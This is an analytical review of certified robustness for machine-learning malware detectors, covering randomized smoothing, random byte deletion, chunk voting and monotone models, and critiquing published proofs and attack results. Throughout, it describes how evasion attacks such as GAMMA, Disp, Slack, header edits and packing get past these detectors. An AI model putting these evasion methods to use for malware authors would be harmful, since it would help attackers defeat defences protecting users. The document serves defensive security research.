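Adding examples of successful attacks to the training data is simpler, but it can make a model easier to evade with other kinds of attack. Kantchelian and colleagues added more than 11 million altered images, each with at most 28 changed pixels, over 1,000 rounds of boosting. The resulting model was the hardest of those tested to evade by changing a few pixels, but it was easier to evade than ordinary boosted trees when the attacker could spread small changes over many pixels.

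### Pricing each feature

A uniform bound treats every feature as equally easy to change in both directions, which is wrong for trusted signatures and many other security features. The cost-aware method gives each feature its own range, from x − l to x + h, where l is small if the feature is hard to lower and h is small if it is hard to raise.

Yizheng Chen and colleagues tested it on the Twitter links that later served for the global properties. They sorted the cost of lowering and raising each of the 25 features into four levels. Some examples are:

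| Feature | Cost of lowering it | Cost of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtags in the post | Negligible | Low |
| Tweets by the account | Negligible | Medium |
| Domains per server address hosting the final pages | High | Negligible |
| Distance between the servers in a chain of redirects | High | Negligible |
| Server addresses per final page | Low | High |

The final pages hold the harmful content, so spammers keep them on servers whose owners ignore complaints. Putting fewer domains on each address means renting more of these expensive servers. Tweeting more costs no money, but an account that tweets far more than others attracts attention.

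In one setting, training allowed a feature to change by 12 percent of its maximum if the cost to the attacker was negligible, 6 percent if it was low, 3 percent if it was medium and not at all if it was high. The researchers then used the exact solver to find the lowest-cost evasion, weighting each change by its cost. The average cost was 0.106, about ten times the 0.010 for ordinary trees. The researchers set these costs by their own judgement, and a spammer with a cheap supply of servers would have different costs.

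Larger ranges did not always help. When the researchers increased the first three allowances to 32, 16 and 8 percent, the difficulty of the easiest evasion fell to 0.034. This was probably because so many training examples could then cross any useful threshold that the algorithm had few good splits left. Trees trained with a uniform bound of 0.1 scored 0.156 on the same scale, which made them harder to evade than the best cost-aware model, but they raised far more false alarms.

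Malware detectors could also be trained with feature ranges based on how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. The clique method accepts any box, including one with a different range for each feature, so a verifier could use the same ranges as training. A range could have no upper limit for features such as imports, which an attacker can add freely. If the threat model only lets attackers increase feature values, monotone boosted trees provide a robustness guarantee without any search.

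### What one inserted section does to the features

The uniform bound and the cost-based ranges both let each feature vary independently, but a single edit to a Windows program changes many EMBER features together. For example, suppose an attacker adds a section of 50,000 zero bytes to a 100,000-byte program that is 20 percent zeros. Ignoring small changes to the headers, zeros now make up 46.7 percent of the file, and the share of every other byte value falls by a third.

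A bound of 0.015 on each feature does not cover this edit, which raises the share of zero bytes by 0.267. A limit of three changed features does not cover it either, because the edit changes up to 256 byte shares and other features. Yet an attacker can make the edit easily. Verifiers that handle more trees, such as SViM, do not solve this problem.

A defender could widen the box until it covers every possible insertion of up to 50,000 bytes. Since the original bytes make up at least two thirds of the resulting file, a byte value with an original share of h can end up with a share between two thirds of h and two thirds of h plus one third. A value that makes up 0.4 percent of the original file, which is about average, could range from 0.27 to 33.6 percent. A certificate over this box would cover the changes to the byte histogram if the other features also had suitable ranges.

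But the box also contains many points that no real file could produce. At its upper corner, all 256 byte shares are at their maximum and add up to 8,600 percent instead of 100. A detector could resist every real insertion and still fail verification because of such a point. The wide ranges would also severely limit large-spread training, because thresholds on the same byte share in different trees would have to be so far apart that hardly any feature could appear in two trees.

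A better description would keep the link between the features. When the attacker adds exactly 50,000 bytes, the reachable histograms are essentially those in which every share is at least two thirds of its old value and all the shares add up to 100 percent. Both conditions are linear, so a mixed-integer program can include them. Kantchelian and colleagues show how to add a simpler link, which requires exactly one of a group of yes-or-no features to be on. Their program records only which thresholds a feature has passed, so for byte shares it would also need a variable for the value of each share.

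The clique method could not as easily use the constraint that a histogram totals 100 percent. It relies on the fact that if every pair of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a common region, but that region may contain no histogram with the right total. If the verifier ignored the total, the bound would still be valid, but it would again count impossible files.

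## When is a claimed guarantee valid?

A loose bound only means that a detector gets fewer certificates. A more serious problem is a certificate that is false, or one that holds for a model but not for the product that contains it.

### Gaussian noise on some of the features

Giri and colleagues certify a Windows malware detector built from boosted trees and 2,381 EMBER features, which they divide into groups of about 50. To judge a program, the detector makes 50 altered copies of its feature list. In each copy it sets a random fifth of the groups to zero, then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 to a tenth of the remaining features. The majority label is the verdict. From the votes, Giri and colleagues compute p, a lower bound on the true share of the winning label, and then a certified radius

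R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 96 percent of normally distributed values are below the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.96) is 1.75. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared feature changes.

The formula comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which proves it for noise added independently to every feature of every copy. An example with one feature shows why this matters. If the base classifier flags a file when the feature is at least t, and every copy gets noise of 0.3, then 96 percent of the copies reach t only if the file's value is 1.75 × 0.3 = 0.525 above t. An attacker must therefore lower the feature by 0.525 before half the copies fall short, so the vote share measures the file's distance from the threshold. Cohen and colleagues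 show that no base classifier with the same vote share can do worse than this, so the formula holds for all of them.

When a feature is unchanged in most copies, the vote share no longer measures distance. Under the settings of Giri and colleagues, a feature is zero in 20 percent of the copies, noisy in 8 percent (a tenth of the other 80) and unchanged in 72 percent. For example, a base classifier could flag any file in which this feature is exactly zero or at least t, where t is well above zero, and a file could have a value of exactly t.

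| Feature in the copy | Share of copies | Malicious votes, value at t | Malicious votes, value just below t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 72% | 72% | 0% |
| Zero | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Noisy | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | 96% | 24% |

The formula gives a radius of 0.525 for a true share of 96 percent. With an allowance for sampling error at 99.9 percent confidence, which Giri and colleagues use, 48 votes out of 50 give a radius of about 0.2. But the true radius is zero, because an arbitrarily small decrease in the feature flips the verdict. The example gets slightly worse with the settings from one of their experiments, which zeroes only a tenth of the groups and halves the noise, with a fall from 95.5 to 14.5 percent.

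This argument is about the formula, so it shows that the vote cannot rule out such a weakness, not that the trained detector has one. The rule in the example is plausible because training zeroes features only in copies of malware, which could teach the trees that a zero is suspicious. But the detector raised few false alarms when it zeroed features of harmless test files, so it cannot have learned this very broadly.

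No other formula based only on the vote would give a valid guarantee at these settings. A base classifier could change its answer on every copy in which the detector does not zero or disturb the edited feature, and here those copies are a majority. To certify even a tiny change, the detector would have to zero or disturb each feature in at least half of the copies.

Giri and colleagues also search for the largest σ at which p stays above one half, and describe the result as the maximum certified radius. But Φ⁻¹(p) is close to zero when p is close to one half, so a larger σ can give a smaller radius. Also, if the search gives each file its own σ, it might choose a different σ for a file and its edited version, whereas the theorem compares the two under the same noise. AdaptDel, which varies its deletion rate with the length of a text, needed a new proof for this reason.

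Even a valid radius of this size would cover very little. With σ at 0.3, 50 unanimous votes give a radius of at most 0.3. If the features are on EMBER's original scale, appending a single byte changes the file size by 1, which already exceeds the radius. Giri and colleagues describe verdicts within the radius as "mathematically guaranteed to remain stable" regardless of the changes made by PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's machine code without changing its behaviour. As evidence that these changes are small, they report that most rewritten programs have a cosine similarity of over 99 percent with the original. But cosine similarity compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, so two lists with large entries can point almost the same way and still be thousands of units apart. The detector caught 99.86 percent of the rewritten malware, only slightly more than the 99.80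 percent caught by the ordinary trees.

### Small changes to a proof, and large ones to a setting

Researchers can also introduce errors when they adapt a correct proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* proves its bound for overwritten blocks by showing that each label's count can change by at most Δ, so the lead can shrink by at most 2Δ. For insertions, it repeats the argument with Δ in place of 2Δ, even though the argument still allows both counts to change by Δ. As a result, the insertion condition is one vote too small for some files.

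The same paper compares chunk voting with random deletion. Gibert and colleagues give the probability of removing a byte as 3 percent and attribute this value to the original work, but Huang and colleagues removed 97 percent of bytes in their attack tests and kept 3 percent. The running times suggest that Gibert and colleagues did use 3 percent, rather than just misreporting the setting. Classifying the shortened copies took almost as long as classifying full-length copies, which would be odd if 97 percent of the bytes were gone.

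If the detector really deleted only 3 percent of bytes, it had no certificate, because an altered byte would survive in 97 percent of the copies and the largest possible radius, log(1/2)/log(0.03), rounds down to zero. The comparison also used 20 copies per file instead of thousands. At 97 percent deletion, 20 unanimous votes would certify a radius of 14 bytes, while the maximum is 22. Attack results from such a version are poor evidence about the detector that Huang and colleagues certified.

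### Five percent of how many files?

Huang and colleagues accept a 5 percent chance of error for each file. Over the 13,904 programs in the Sleipnir2 test set, this allows an average of up to 695 false certificates. The real number is probably much lower, because a certificate is false only if the sample overestimates the vote share and the base classifier also comes close to the worst case that the proof assumes. But for a company that scans a million files a day, the confidence level alone still allows an average of up to 50,000 false certificates a day.

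Requiring a lower error rate reduces the certified radius only slightly. If all 4,000 copies get the same label at a deletion rate of 99.5 percent, the radius is 137 bytes at an error rate of 5 percent and 136 bytes at one in a million. About 280 more votes for the same label would restore the lost byte. If only 3,800 of the 4,000 votes agree, the same change in error rate reduces the radius from 117 to 112 bytes.

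A guarantee can also cover a whole test set jointly. Dividing the 5 percent error rate by the 13,904 files in the set gives about 3.6 in a million per file, which keeps the chance of even one false certificate in the set to at most 5 percent. The radius for a unanimous file is still 137 bytes, so I see no good reason to stay at 5 percent per file.

Sampling causes another problem, which a stricter error rate does not remove. The certificate concerns the true vote share, which a working detector can only estimate. Suppose a file gets 4,000 unanimous malicious votes and is then edited in 137 places. In the worst case, its true malicious share is now 50.2 percent, which is still a majority, so the certificate is correct. But a detector that uses 1,000 random copies would label the file benign about 43 percent of the time, and an attacker could send many variants. With 120 edits, that risk falls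 to about 0.1 percent.

As a safeguard, the full procedure of Huang and colleagues abstains when the second sample fails to confirm a majority, so it would usually abstain on the file with 137 edits. The defender then has to treat an abstention as suspicious, because the guarantee fails near the edge of the certified radius if the product lets such files through.

### What happens to the file first

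MalConv has a maximum input length, and Huang and colleagues cut every file to two megabytes. They do not specify whether they cut before or after the random deletion. Cutting afterwards does not affect the proof, because the cut is then part of the base classifier, which can be any function.

If the cut comes first, one inserted byte has two effects on a long file. It adds a byte to the part that the detector reads and pushes another out at the end. With r inserted bytes, the two shortened files differ by r insertions and r deletions, which looks like twice as many edits as the attacker made. Fortunately, the bound for mixed edits, pˢ⁺ᵃ − (1 − μ)pᵃ⁻ᵈ, depends on the combination. With no substitutions and with a and d both equal to r, it becomes

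pʳ − (1 − μ) = μ − 1 + pʳ,

the same as for r overwritten bytes. The general radius for edit distance therefore survives the cut.

The larger radius for an attacker who only deletes bytes does not hold if the detector cuts the file at two megabytes. Each deleted byte moves a byte from beyond the cutoff into the part the detector reads, so the attacker can bring in new content by deletion alone. For a unanimous file, the radius against deletion is 1,297 bytes if the detector reads the whole file, but only 137 if it cuts the file first.

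A minimum length would be more damaging. Huang and colleagues use a 500-byte minimum in training. If it also applied when the detector votes, the proof would fail for small files, because whether each byte survived would depend on how many others did. Padding a short copy after the deletion does not invalidate the proof.

Truncating long files weakens chunk voting. For example, a detector might read at most 2,000 chunks, and a program might fill all of them, with 1,400 malicious votes and 600 benign ones. If the attacker inserts 600 benign chunks near the front, the malicious side should still win by 1,400 votes to 1,200, and the insertion certificate covers this case. But truncation removes the last 600 chunks. If those were all malicious, only 800 malicious votes remain against 1,200 benign ones. Each inserted chunk can therefore reduce the malicious lead by two votes instead of one. Gibert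 and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding programs larger than one megabyte, which a product on a user's computer cannot do. Saha and colleagues truncate DRSM's input at two megabytes, so a long enough insertion after the headers would push the rest of the original program past that limit.

Alignment, which pads each section to a whole number of chunks, has a different weak point. The detector reads the section boundaries from the section table, which the attacker can edit. Suppose a code section of 409,600 bytes fills 100 chunks of 4,096 bytes, and the attacker adds a 40-byte entry for a new section starting 512 bytes into the code. If the detector's parser accepts the entry and starts a new series of chunks there, nearly all the later chunk boundaries in the code move. Close to 100 votes may then change, while the certificate would have allowed for changes to only one or two header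 chunks.

An attack that makes the section table inconsistent may succeed, depending on whether Windows still runs the program and how the parser handles overlapping sections. The proof relies on untested assumptions about both. To rule out the attack, the defender would have to reject files with inconsistent tables or prove that the parser finds the same section boundaries after every edit in the threat model.

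Some edited files may also make the parser fail. Giri and colleagues wrote a fallback routine that replaces invalid characters in malformed files before extracting the features, so their certificate starts from the repaired data. Researchers can exclude files that fail from their tests, but a product has to return an answer. If it passes unreadable files as benign, an attacker who can crash the parser can evade detection without fooling the classifier. Flagging all unreadable files prevents this kind of evasion but causes more false alarms.

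### One certified model in a chain of several

Commercial antivirus products usually combine several detectors. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built an open imitation of such a product, called OBELISK. Its first stage compares the file with 236 signatures of known malware and a list of known harmless files. Files that match neither go to boosted trees with EMBER features. The last stage is a neural network that classifies files using a report of what the program did in an emulator. No stage has a certificate, but the design lets researchers work out how useful a certificate for one stage would be.

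Emulation is slow, so most versions of OBELISK use the trees alone to classify the clear cases. The trees label a file benign if its estimated probability of being malware is at most δ, and malicious if the probability is at least 1 − δ. Files in between go to the emulator. In the version that filters out the most files, δ is 3.7 percent.

An ordinary certificate guarantees that a malicious verdict stays on its side of the 50 percent line. In this chain, a file just above that line goes to the emulator, and the last stage can still call it benign. The relevant thresholds are 96.3 and 3.7 percent. Suppose random deletion replaced the trees, with the malicious vote share as the probability. A file with 4,000 unanimous malicious votes would then have three different radii at a deletion rate of 99.5 percent:

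- Up to 7 edits, the second stage still flags the file, and the verdict of the whole chain is safe.
- Up to 137 edits, a majority of the votes stays malicious, which by itself settles nothing here.
- Up to 652 edits, the second stage cannot clear the file, so the last stage at least gets to examine it.

A certificate for the last stage would be useless for a file that the second stage had already cleared. Two certified detectors can also be combined directly. For a malicious file, the larger of their two radii applies if the product flags a file when either detector does, and the smaller applies if both must flag it.

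The attacks by Ponte and colleagues show how much the connections between stages matter in practice. They modified 700 malicious programs by adding sections from harmless software or appending bytes. In the version where the trees can flag files but never clear them, the signatures stopped about 75 percent of attacks when the attackers did not know the signatures, and about 25 percent when they did. This version was the most robust against almost every kind of attacker. When δ was 3.7 percent, many attacks got through the whole chain by evading the trees alone.

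In the version that was fastest to train, the last stage was trained on only 3,373 reports instead of 67,611, all from files that the earlier stages had marked as doubtful. This last stage stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The attacks targeted only the first two stages, because Ponte and colleagues found no stable public tools for attacking the third. An attacker who had such tools would probably do at least as well.

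## Do the guarantees cover the edits that attackers make?

A valid certificate does not help if the attacker's edit falls outside the set it covers. Published attacks on Windows malware detectors range from a few altered header fields to megabytes of added content. Random byte deletion provably stops only the smallest of these attacks, while chunk voting also stops many that change tens of kilobytes. Neither method gives a guarantee against packing, which replaces almost every byte of a program and is common in Windows malware.

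### How large the published attacks are

Huang and colleagues ran five attacks on 500 malicious programs from Sleipnir2 and measured the edit distance between each program and its altered version. The table compares the median distances with the two kinds of byte certificate. For random deletion, it assumes a deletion rate of 99.5 percent, which limits the certified radius to 138 bytes. For chunk voting, it assumes 512-byte chunks and a nearly unanimous vote.

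| Attack | What it changes | Median edit distance | Random deletion | Chunk voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | Header fields that do not affect how the program runs, such as section names | 17 bytes | Covered | Covered, except in tiny files |
| HDOS | Unused bytes in the DOS header, a remnant of older systems | 58 bytes | Covered | Covered, except in tiny files |
| Disp | Pieces of code, which it moves to a new section, leaving filler instructions behind | 17.2 KB | Not covered | Covered only in large files |
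| Slack | Unused space between sections or at the end of the file | 34.7 KB | Not covered | Covered in files above roughly 80 KB |
| GAMMA | Adds sections copied from harmless programs | 2.10 MB | Not covered | Covered only in files longer than the addition |

The two header attacks change at most 58 bytes. Since certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91 percent at 128 bytes, most test files have a certificate that covers both attacks. Chunk voting covers them too, and a lead of four votes is enough if the headers fill two chunks.

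Disp's median edit is about 125 times the limit for random deletion, and tuning the defense does not raise the limit enough to cover it. Requiring only 5 percent of votes to be malicious for a malicious verdict raises the median radius for malware to 578 bytes. Combining the highest deletion rate that Huang and colleagues tested, 99.9 percent, with their lowest voting threshold, 0.5 percent, would raise the limit to 5,295 bytes, still less than a third of Disp's median.

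For chunk voting, the arrangement of the edits matters as much as their total size. If the 34.7 KB that Slack fills lies in five equal blocks, the blocks touch at most 75 chunks. The certificate then needs a lead of 150 votes, which a 77 KB file has if all its chunks vote the same way. Disp changes fewer bytes but scatters them through the code. If it overwrites 8,600 bytes in 20-byte pieces and moves the same amount to a new section, the 430 pieces could touch 860 chunks. With the new section and two header chunks included, the certificate would need a lead of 1,741 votes, which would require a unanimous file of about 890 KB.

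### Where each method stops

Random deletion could cover GAMMA's edits only at a deletion rate too high for the detector to be useful. With an even threshold, the largest possible radius is about 0.69 divided by the share of bytes kept, so a radius of 2.1 million bytes would require keeping about one byte in three million. At that rate, 72 percent of the copies of a one-megabyte program would be empty. The base classifier gives every empty copy the same label, so that label would win the vote for every program of that size, malicious or harmless.

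Lowering the threshold to 1 percent would let the detector keep only one byte in 456,000, or about two bytes of a one-megabyte program. Even Disp would require keeping only one byte in 25,000, or 40 bytes per megabyte.

No proof could certify an edit distance of 2.1 million for a one-megabyte program, because an attacker with that many edits can replace the whole program with a harmless one of the same length. A detector with such a certificate would have to give both programs the same verdict. A guarantee against insertions alone avoids this problem, because the malware stays in the file. Restricting the guarantee to insertions doesn't raise the limit for random deletion, but it does help monotone classifiers, which can withstand GAMMA attacks of any size if adding sections never lowers the value of any feature they use.

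Chunk voting can certify against much larger edits than random deletion can, but not against edits larger than the file itself. If a 200 KB program is split into 391 chunks and 80 percent of them vote malicious, the certificate covers an overwritten block of about 59 KB or an insertion of about 119 KB. GAMMA's median addition would make more than 4,100 new chunks, over ten times as many as the program has.

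This limit also shows up in practice. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert and colleagues inserted increasing amounts of harmless code into malware. Detection by chunk voting fell sharply once the added code was at least as long as the original file. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the vote works could exploit this.

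### Random deletion under attack

A certified detector may still correctly classify a file outside the certified set, so researchers also attack these detectors to test them beyond the proof. Huang and colleagues did this at a deletion rate of 97 percent, where no certified radius can exceed 22 bytes. Only HField's median edit is that small. The paper describes both header attacks, HField and HDOS, as mostly within the certificates, but for HDOS this is true only at higher deletion rates, such as 99.5 percent.

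The tests used 500 malicious programs from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. Each attack ran five times per program, for up to 200 rounds, and counted as successful if any run produced a benign verdict. Disp and Slack can use the network's gradients to choose their bytes, but a majority vote has no useful gradient. These attacks therefore used a smooth stand-in for the detector, which averages the base classifier's probabilities instead of counting votes. The table gives success rates in percent, and lower is better for the defender.

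| Attack | Sleipnir2, ordinary MalConv | Sleipnir2, random deletion | VTFeed, ordinary MalConv | VTFeed, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| HDOS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disp, without gradients | 0.8 | 0 | 10.9 | 0 |
| Disp, with gradients | 73.8 | 56.7 | 94.1 | 74.5 |
| Slack, with gradients | 57.9 | 85.3 | 96.0 | 43.9 |
| GAMMA | 99.2 | 54.1 | 76.2 | 100 |

Random deletion helped against Disp on both datasets, although Disp's edits are hundreds of times larger than the certified radius. For Slack and GAMMA, the two attacks with the largest edits, the effect depended on the dataset. Slack succeeded more often against the smoothed detector than against ordinary MalConv on Sleipnir2, but less than half as often on VTFeed. GAMMA succeeded less often against the smoothed detector on Sleipnir2 and more often on VTFeed.

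Huang and colleagues also tested the smoothed detector on the altered files they had made against ordinary MalConv. Disp succeeded on less than 1 percent of files and Slack on at most 3 percent, so an attacker who can only develop attacks against the undefended model gains little from either. But GAMMA's files evaded the smoothed detector 99.6 percent of the time on Sleipnir2 and every time on VTFeed.

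GAMMA succeeded less often when it attacked the smoothed detector directly (54.1 percent, as in the table) than when it reused files made for another model (99.6 percent), so the direct attack must have missed many evasions. The apparent improvement on Sleipnir2 therefore reflects a weak search. Random deletion gave no real protection against GAMMA on either dataset.

Huang and colleagues suspect that so much harmless content masks the malicious signal, much as a spammer pads an email with innocent words. This is plausible because random deletion removes, on average, the same share of the malware and the added content. If an attacker adds 2.1 MB to a 500 KB program, at least three quarters of an average copy comes from harmless software, whatever the deletion rate.

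### DRSM against nine attacks

Saha and colleagues attacked DRSM, the version of chunk voting with 4 to 24 large windows, using 200 malicious programs that each model had classified correctly. The first eight attacks in the table had full access to the model, while GAMMA could only query it. Success rates are in percent.

| Attack | What it changes | MalConv | DRSM-4 | DRSM-8 | DRSM-12 | DRSM-24 |
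|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append | Adds bytes at the end | 82.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Slack | Fills unused gaps | 79.5 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 1 | 1 |
| DOS extension | Lengthens the DOS header | 98 | 72 | 78 | 12.5 | 1 |
| DOS header, partial | Rewrites some of its bytes | 16.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| DOS header, full | Rewrites all but two essential fields | 49.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Header fields | Rewrites fields in the main header | 26.5 | 10 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
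| Disp | Moves code | 89.5 | 42 | 35.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| IPR | Swaps instructions for equivalent ones | 18 | 9.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| GAMMA | Adds content from harmless programs | 24 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

DRSM resisted Disp and IPR better than MalConv did, even though both attacks make changes throughout the code and so fall outside DRSM's threat model. Saha and colleagues suggest that the changes are spread over several windows and affect each one too little to flip many votes.

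The results for the full header attack show how close the votes were when there were few windows. The DOS header is at the start of the file, inside the first window, so rewriting it can change only one vote. In DRSM-4, where a tie counts as malicious, one changed vote flips the verdict only if the file was tied at two votes each. At least 41.5 percent of the correctly detected programs must therefore have had tied votes. The same reasoning applies to DRSM-8, where close votes are the more likely explanation for the slightly worse results on header edits. Saha and colleagues suggest that the edits may touch more windows, but headers would have to be over 256 KB long for that.

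With 24 windows, each of the nine attacks succeeded on 1 percent of files, or two out of 200. Such different attacks are unlikely to be equally effective, so perhaps the same two programs had votes so close that almost any change was enough. In the other files, windows that contain only padding may have supplied much of the malicious majority, and edits to the program itself cannot change those votes.

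These tests also provide little evidence about large edits. The append and slack attacks were limited to 10 KB, and Disp could change at most 1 percent of the file. A window in DRSM-24 is about 87 KB long, so a 10 KB addition touches at most two windows. GAMMA also seems to have been weak in these tests. It fooled ordinary MalConv on 24 percent of files, compared with 99.2 percent in the tests on Sleipnir2, perhaps because here it saw only the final verdict and ran for only 20 rounds.

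Saha and colleagues also tested a non-negative version of MalConv, and GAMMA evaded it on 45.5 percent of files. But they describe the model as having non-negative weights only in its last layer, and the MalConv they built on ends in a softmax. Either choice breaks the monotonicity proof, so the result is not evidence against detectors for which the proof holds.

### Chunk voting and random deletion in the same test

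Gibert and colleagues attacked both kinds of smoothed detector with the same 500 malicious programs, each no larger than one megabyte. A genetic algorithm chose the added bytes by trying variants and keeping those with the lowest scores. The table gives the percentage of programs that each detector still caught, with MalConv as the base classifier. The last column shows how many programs had a chunk-voting certificate that covered an edit of that size.

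| Attack | Ordinary MalConv | Random deletion | Chunk voting | Chunk voting, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.8 | 96.8 | – |
| 10,000 bytes in gaps and at the end | 85.0 | 73.8 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| 4,096 bytes between headers and first section | 35.6 | 77.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Ten sections from harmless programs (GAMMA) | 26.2 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| Enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2 | 68.6 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
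| All of these combined | 33.0 | 66.0 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

Chunk voting did best against every attack. Its certified figures matter more than its detection rates, because a stronger search for the added bytes could lower only the detection rates. However, the certificates don't cover the small header edits that come with an insertion. Gibert and colleagues concede that the genetic search is less effective than a gradient attack, so the figures for the other two detectors may be too favourable.

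But the edits in this test were modest. Gibert and colleagues limited how much content GAMMA could add, relative to the program's length. Most of the additions must have been much shorter than the file, because certified accuracy was 93.4 percent and no certificate covers an addition as long as the file. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GAMMA's median addition was 2.10 MB, more than twice the length of the longest program in the test by Gibert and colleagues.

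Chunk voting's advantage also depends on the base classifier. With MalConvGCT, a successor to MalConv, the ordinary model detected 93.8 percent of the GAMMA files and chunk voting detected 93.0 percent. On the combined attack, chunk voting was ahead by only two points. Using smaller chunks raised its detection of GAMMA files to 94.6 percent.

The column for random deletion probably describes a different detector from the one Huang and colleagues built, because Gibert and colleagues appear to have deleted 3 percent of the bytes instead of 97 percent. The difference affects the attacks as well as the certificate. At a 3 percent deletion rate, about 9,700 of 10,000 added bytes survive in each copy, in unbroken runs of about 32 bytes on average, so a pattern that the attacker has tuned to look harmless can survive largely intact. At 97 percent, only about 300 of those bytes survive, and nearly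 all of them have lost their original neighbours. The 73.8 percent in the table, which is worse than the ordinary model's result, is therefore weak evidence of how well random deletion works as its inventors used it.

The correct setting might still not have matched chunk voting. At 97 percent deletion, Huang and colleagues' detector still failed against Slack on 85.3 percent of the Sleipnir2 files. The error doesn't affect the comparison between chunk voting and the ordinary models, but a fair comparison between the two certified methods would need a new test.

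### What a small certificate is worth

Certifying robustness to edits of even a hundred bytes or so is arguably worthwhile. Most matches in the YARA test by Huang and colleagues depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker who knows the rules can often escape them with a small edit. A certified model behind the signatures would still catch most of those files if it caught the originals.

Small edits are also a threat to neural networks. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the header attacks hardly ever fooled ordinary MalConv, but those attacks had no access to gradients. When Saha and colleagues gave the full header attack access to the model, its success rate against MalConv rose from 10 to 49.5 percent. A certificate of 137 bytes would rule out most attacks of this size, however much the attacker knows.

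The guarantees may not cover attackers' edits, because attackers have no strong reason to keep them small. Edit distance may reflect the effort behind an attack like Disp, which works in many small rounds. But a single copying operation can add a megabyte with hardly more effort than a kilobyte. A malware author with the source code can also rebuild the program with different compiler settings, which requires no knowledge of the detector and may change most of the machine code.

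*EXE-Bench*, the benchmark of 30 Windows detectors, gives small edits almost no weight in its robustness score. Ponte and colleagues plot the share of attacked files that a detector still catches against the edit distance allowed, and the score is the area under this curve. If the largest edit is 2.1 million bytes, perfect detection up to 137 bytes contributes less than 0.01 percent of the maximum score. Detectors with hand-designed features led on almost all the benchmark's measures, including resistance to attacks. A defender who relies on such scores might prefer an uncertified model.

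The score is biased in the opposite direction from a small certificate. It averages over edit sizes as though an attacker were equally likely to choose any size, so a detector that fails against a 50-byte edit can still score well. A certificate instead measures whether any edit within the limit works.

### Edits found in real malware

Unlike research attacks, which show what is possible, collections of real malware show what malware authors usually do. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (Abuadbba, Lamont and colleagues, 2025) examined about four million reports on Windows files that people submitted to VirusTotal in 2022 and 2023, looking for files that differed as a whole but shared important parts.

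About 80 percent of the files had exactly the same list of imported functions as another file, and about 70 percent shared a section. Within groups of related malware, one of which had 27,091 files, the number of sections and their names, sizes and memory addresses varied most. The overall percentages include harmless software, since the antivirus engines classified 34 to 42 percent of the files as benign.

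Some of these changes are small enough to certify. A section's name takes eight bytes in the section table, and its size and address in memory take four bytes each. The files had about five sections on average, so rewriting all three entries for every section changes at most about 80 bytes in an average file. Random deletion at 99.5 percent can certify a change of that size. But changing a section's address usually requires corrections elsewhere in the program, and adding a section also adds its content.

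The study's hashing results suggest that variants often differ by much more than a hundred bytes. An ordinary cryptographic hash, which changes completely when one byte changes, linked only 16 to 18.5 percent of the files. A fuzzy hash, which stays similar after small edits, linked 17.9 to 20.7 percent. If most variants were within a hundred bytes of each other, the fuzzy hash should have linked far more. This argument is weaker if Abuadbba and colleagues counted only identical fuzzy hashes as a match.

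The study therefore gives some support to certificates that let parts of a file change freely. Monotone import features would help against an author who keeps the imports and alters everything else. Chunk voting would benefit from any unchanged section that makes up enough of the file to hold the majority of votes. Edit distance is a poor fit because it grows with every byte the author replaces, even when the malicious code stays the same.

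### Packed programs

Packing, which keeps a program compressed or encrypted until it runs, is the hardest case. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) describes it as the file transformation that most influences malware detection. Malware authors use it to hide the malicious part of a program and hinder analysts.

*ViPER* (2026) labelled 76.2 percent of 100,000 malicious Windows programs and 73.1 percent of 100,000 benign ones as packed. The label also covers installers, so the share with a packer in the narrow sense is lower. Even so, a certificate that ignores packing leaves out a routine step in producing Windows malware.

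*MALET & Katalina* (2026) found packers in only 610 macOS malware samples, or 1.36 percent. If similar certificates existed for macOS programs, packing would be a much weaker objection to them.

Suppose a malware author re-encrypts a 500 KB program with a new random key. On average, 255 of every 256 encrypted bytes differ from the old byte in the same position. The edit distance is therefore hundreds of kilobytes, and the vote from every encrypted chunk may change. A certificate for the first packed file does not cover the second, although both run the same program.

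A certificate covers changes to the finished file, but an attacker can change the program before packing it. With many compression methods, changing one byte near the start of the input alters much of the output that follows. A one-byte edit to the program may therefore produce a packed file far outside the certified radius.

A detector may still flag malware after it has been packed, because packing alone does not make it look harmless. The detector could learn to recognise the packer, but nearly three quarters of the benign files in *ViPER* are labelled as packed, so flagging every packed program would cause far too many false alarms.

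Guarantees based on a program's behaviour are more promising. Ponte and colleagues note that a program may unpack or download components only while it runs, which is why commercial products add dynamic analysis after the static model. The monotone detector of Incer and colleagues already used some features from a sandbox, and repacking a program leaves most of its file accesses and registry changes unchanged. A guarantee built on those features could survive packing. It could not also rely on the imports listed in the file, because a packer can hide them, and the proof holds only if an attacker cannot lower the value of the features it uses.

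## What do the guarantees cost?

Certified detectors make more mistakes than undefended ones on ordinary files, and some take hundreds of times as long to run. The table compares each certified detector with an undefended one that the same researchers trained on the same data. The last two rows give the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of clean accuracy. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one, so guessing would give 50 percent.

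| Detector | Dataset | Undefended | Defended | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion, 99.5% | Sleipnir2 | 98.9% | 96.5% | 0.5% for both |
| Random deletion, 99.9% | Sleipnir2 | 98.9% | 83.7% | 0.5% for both |
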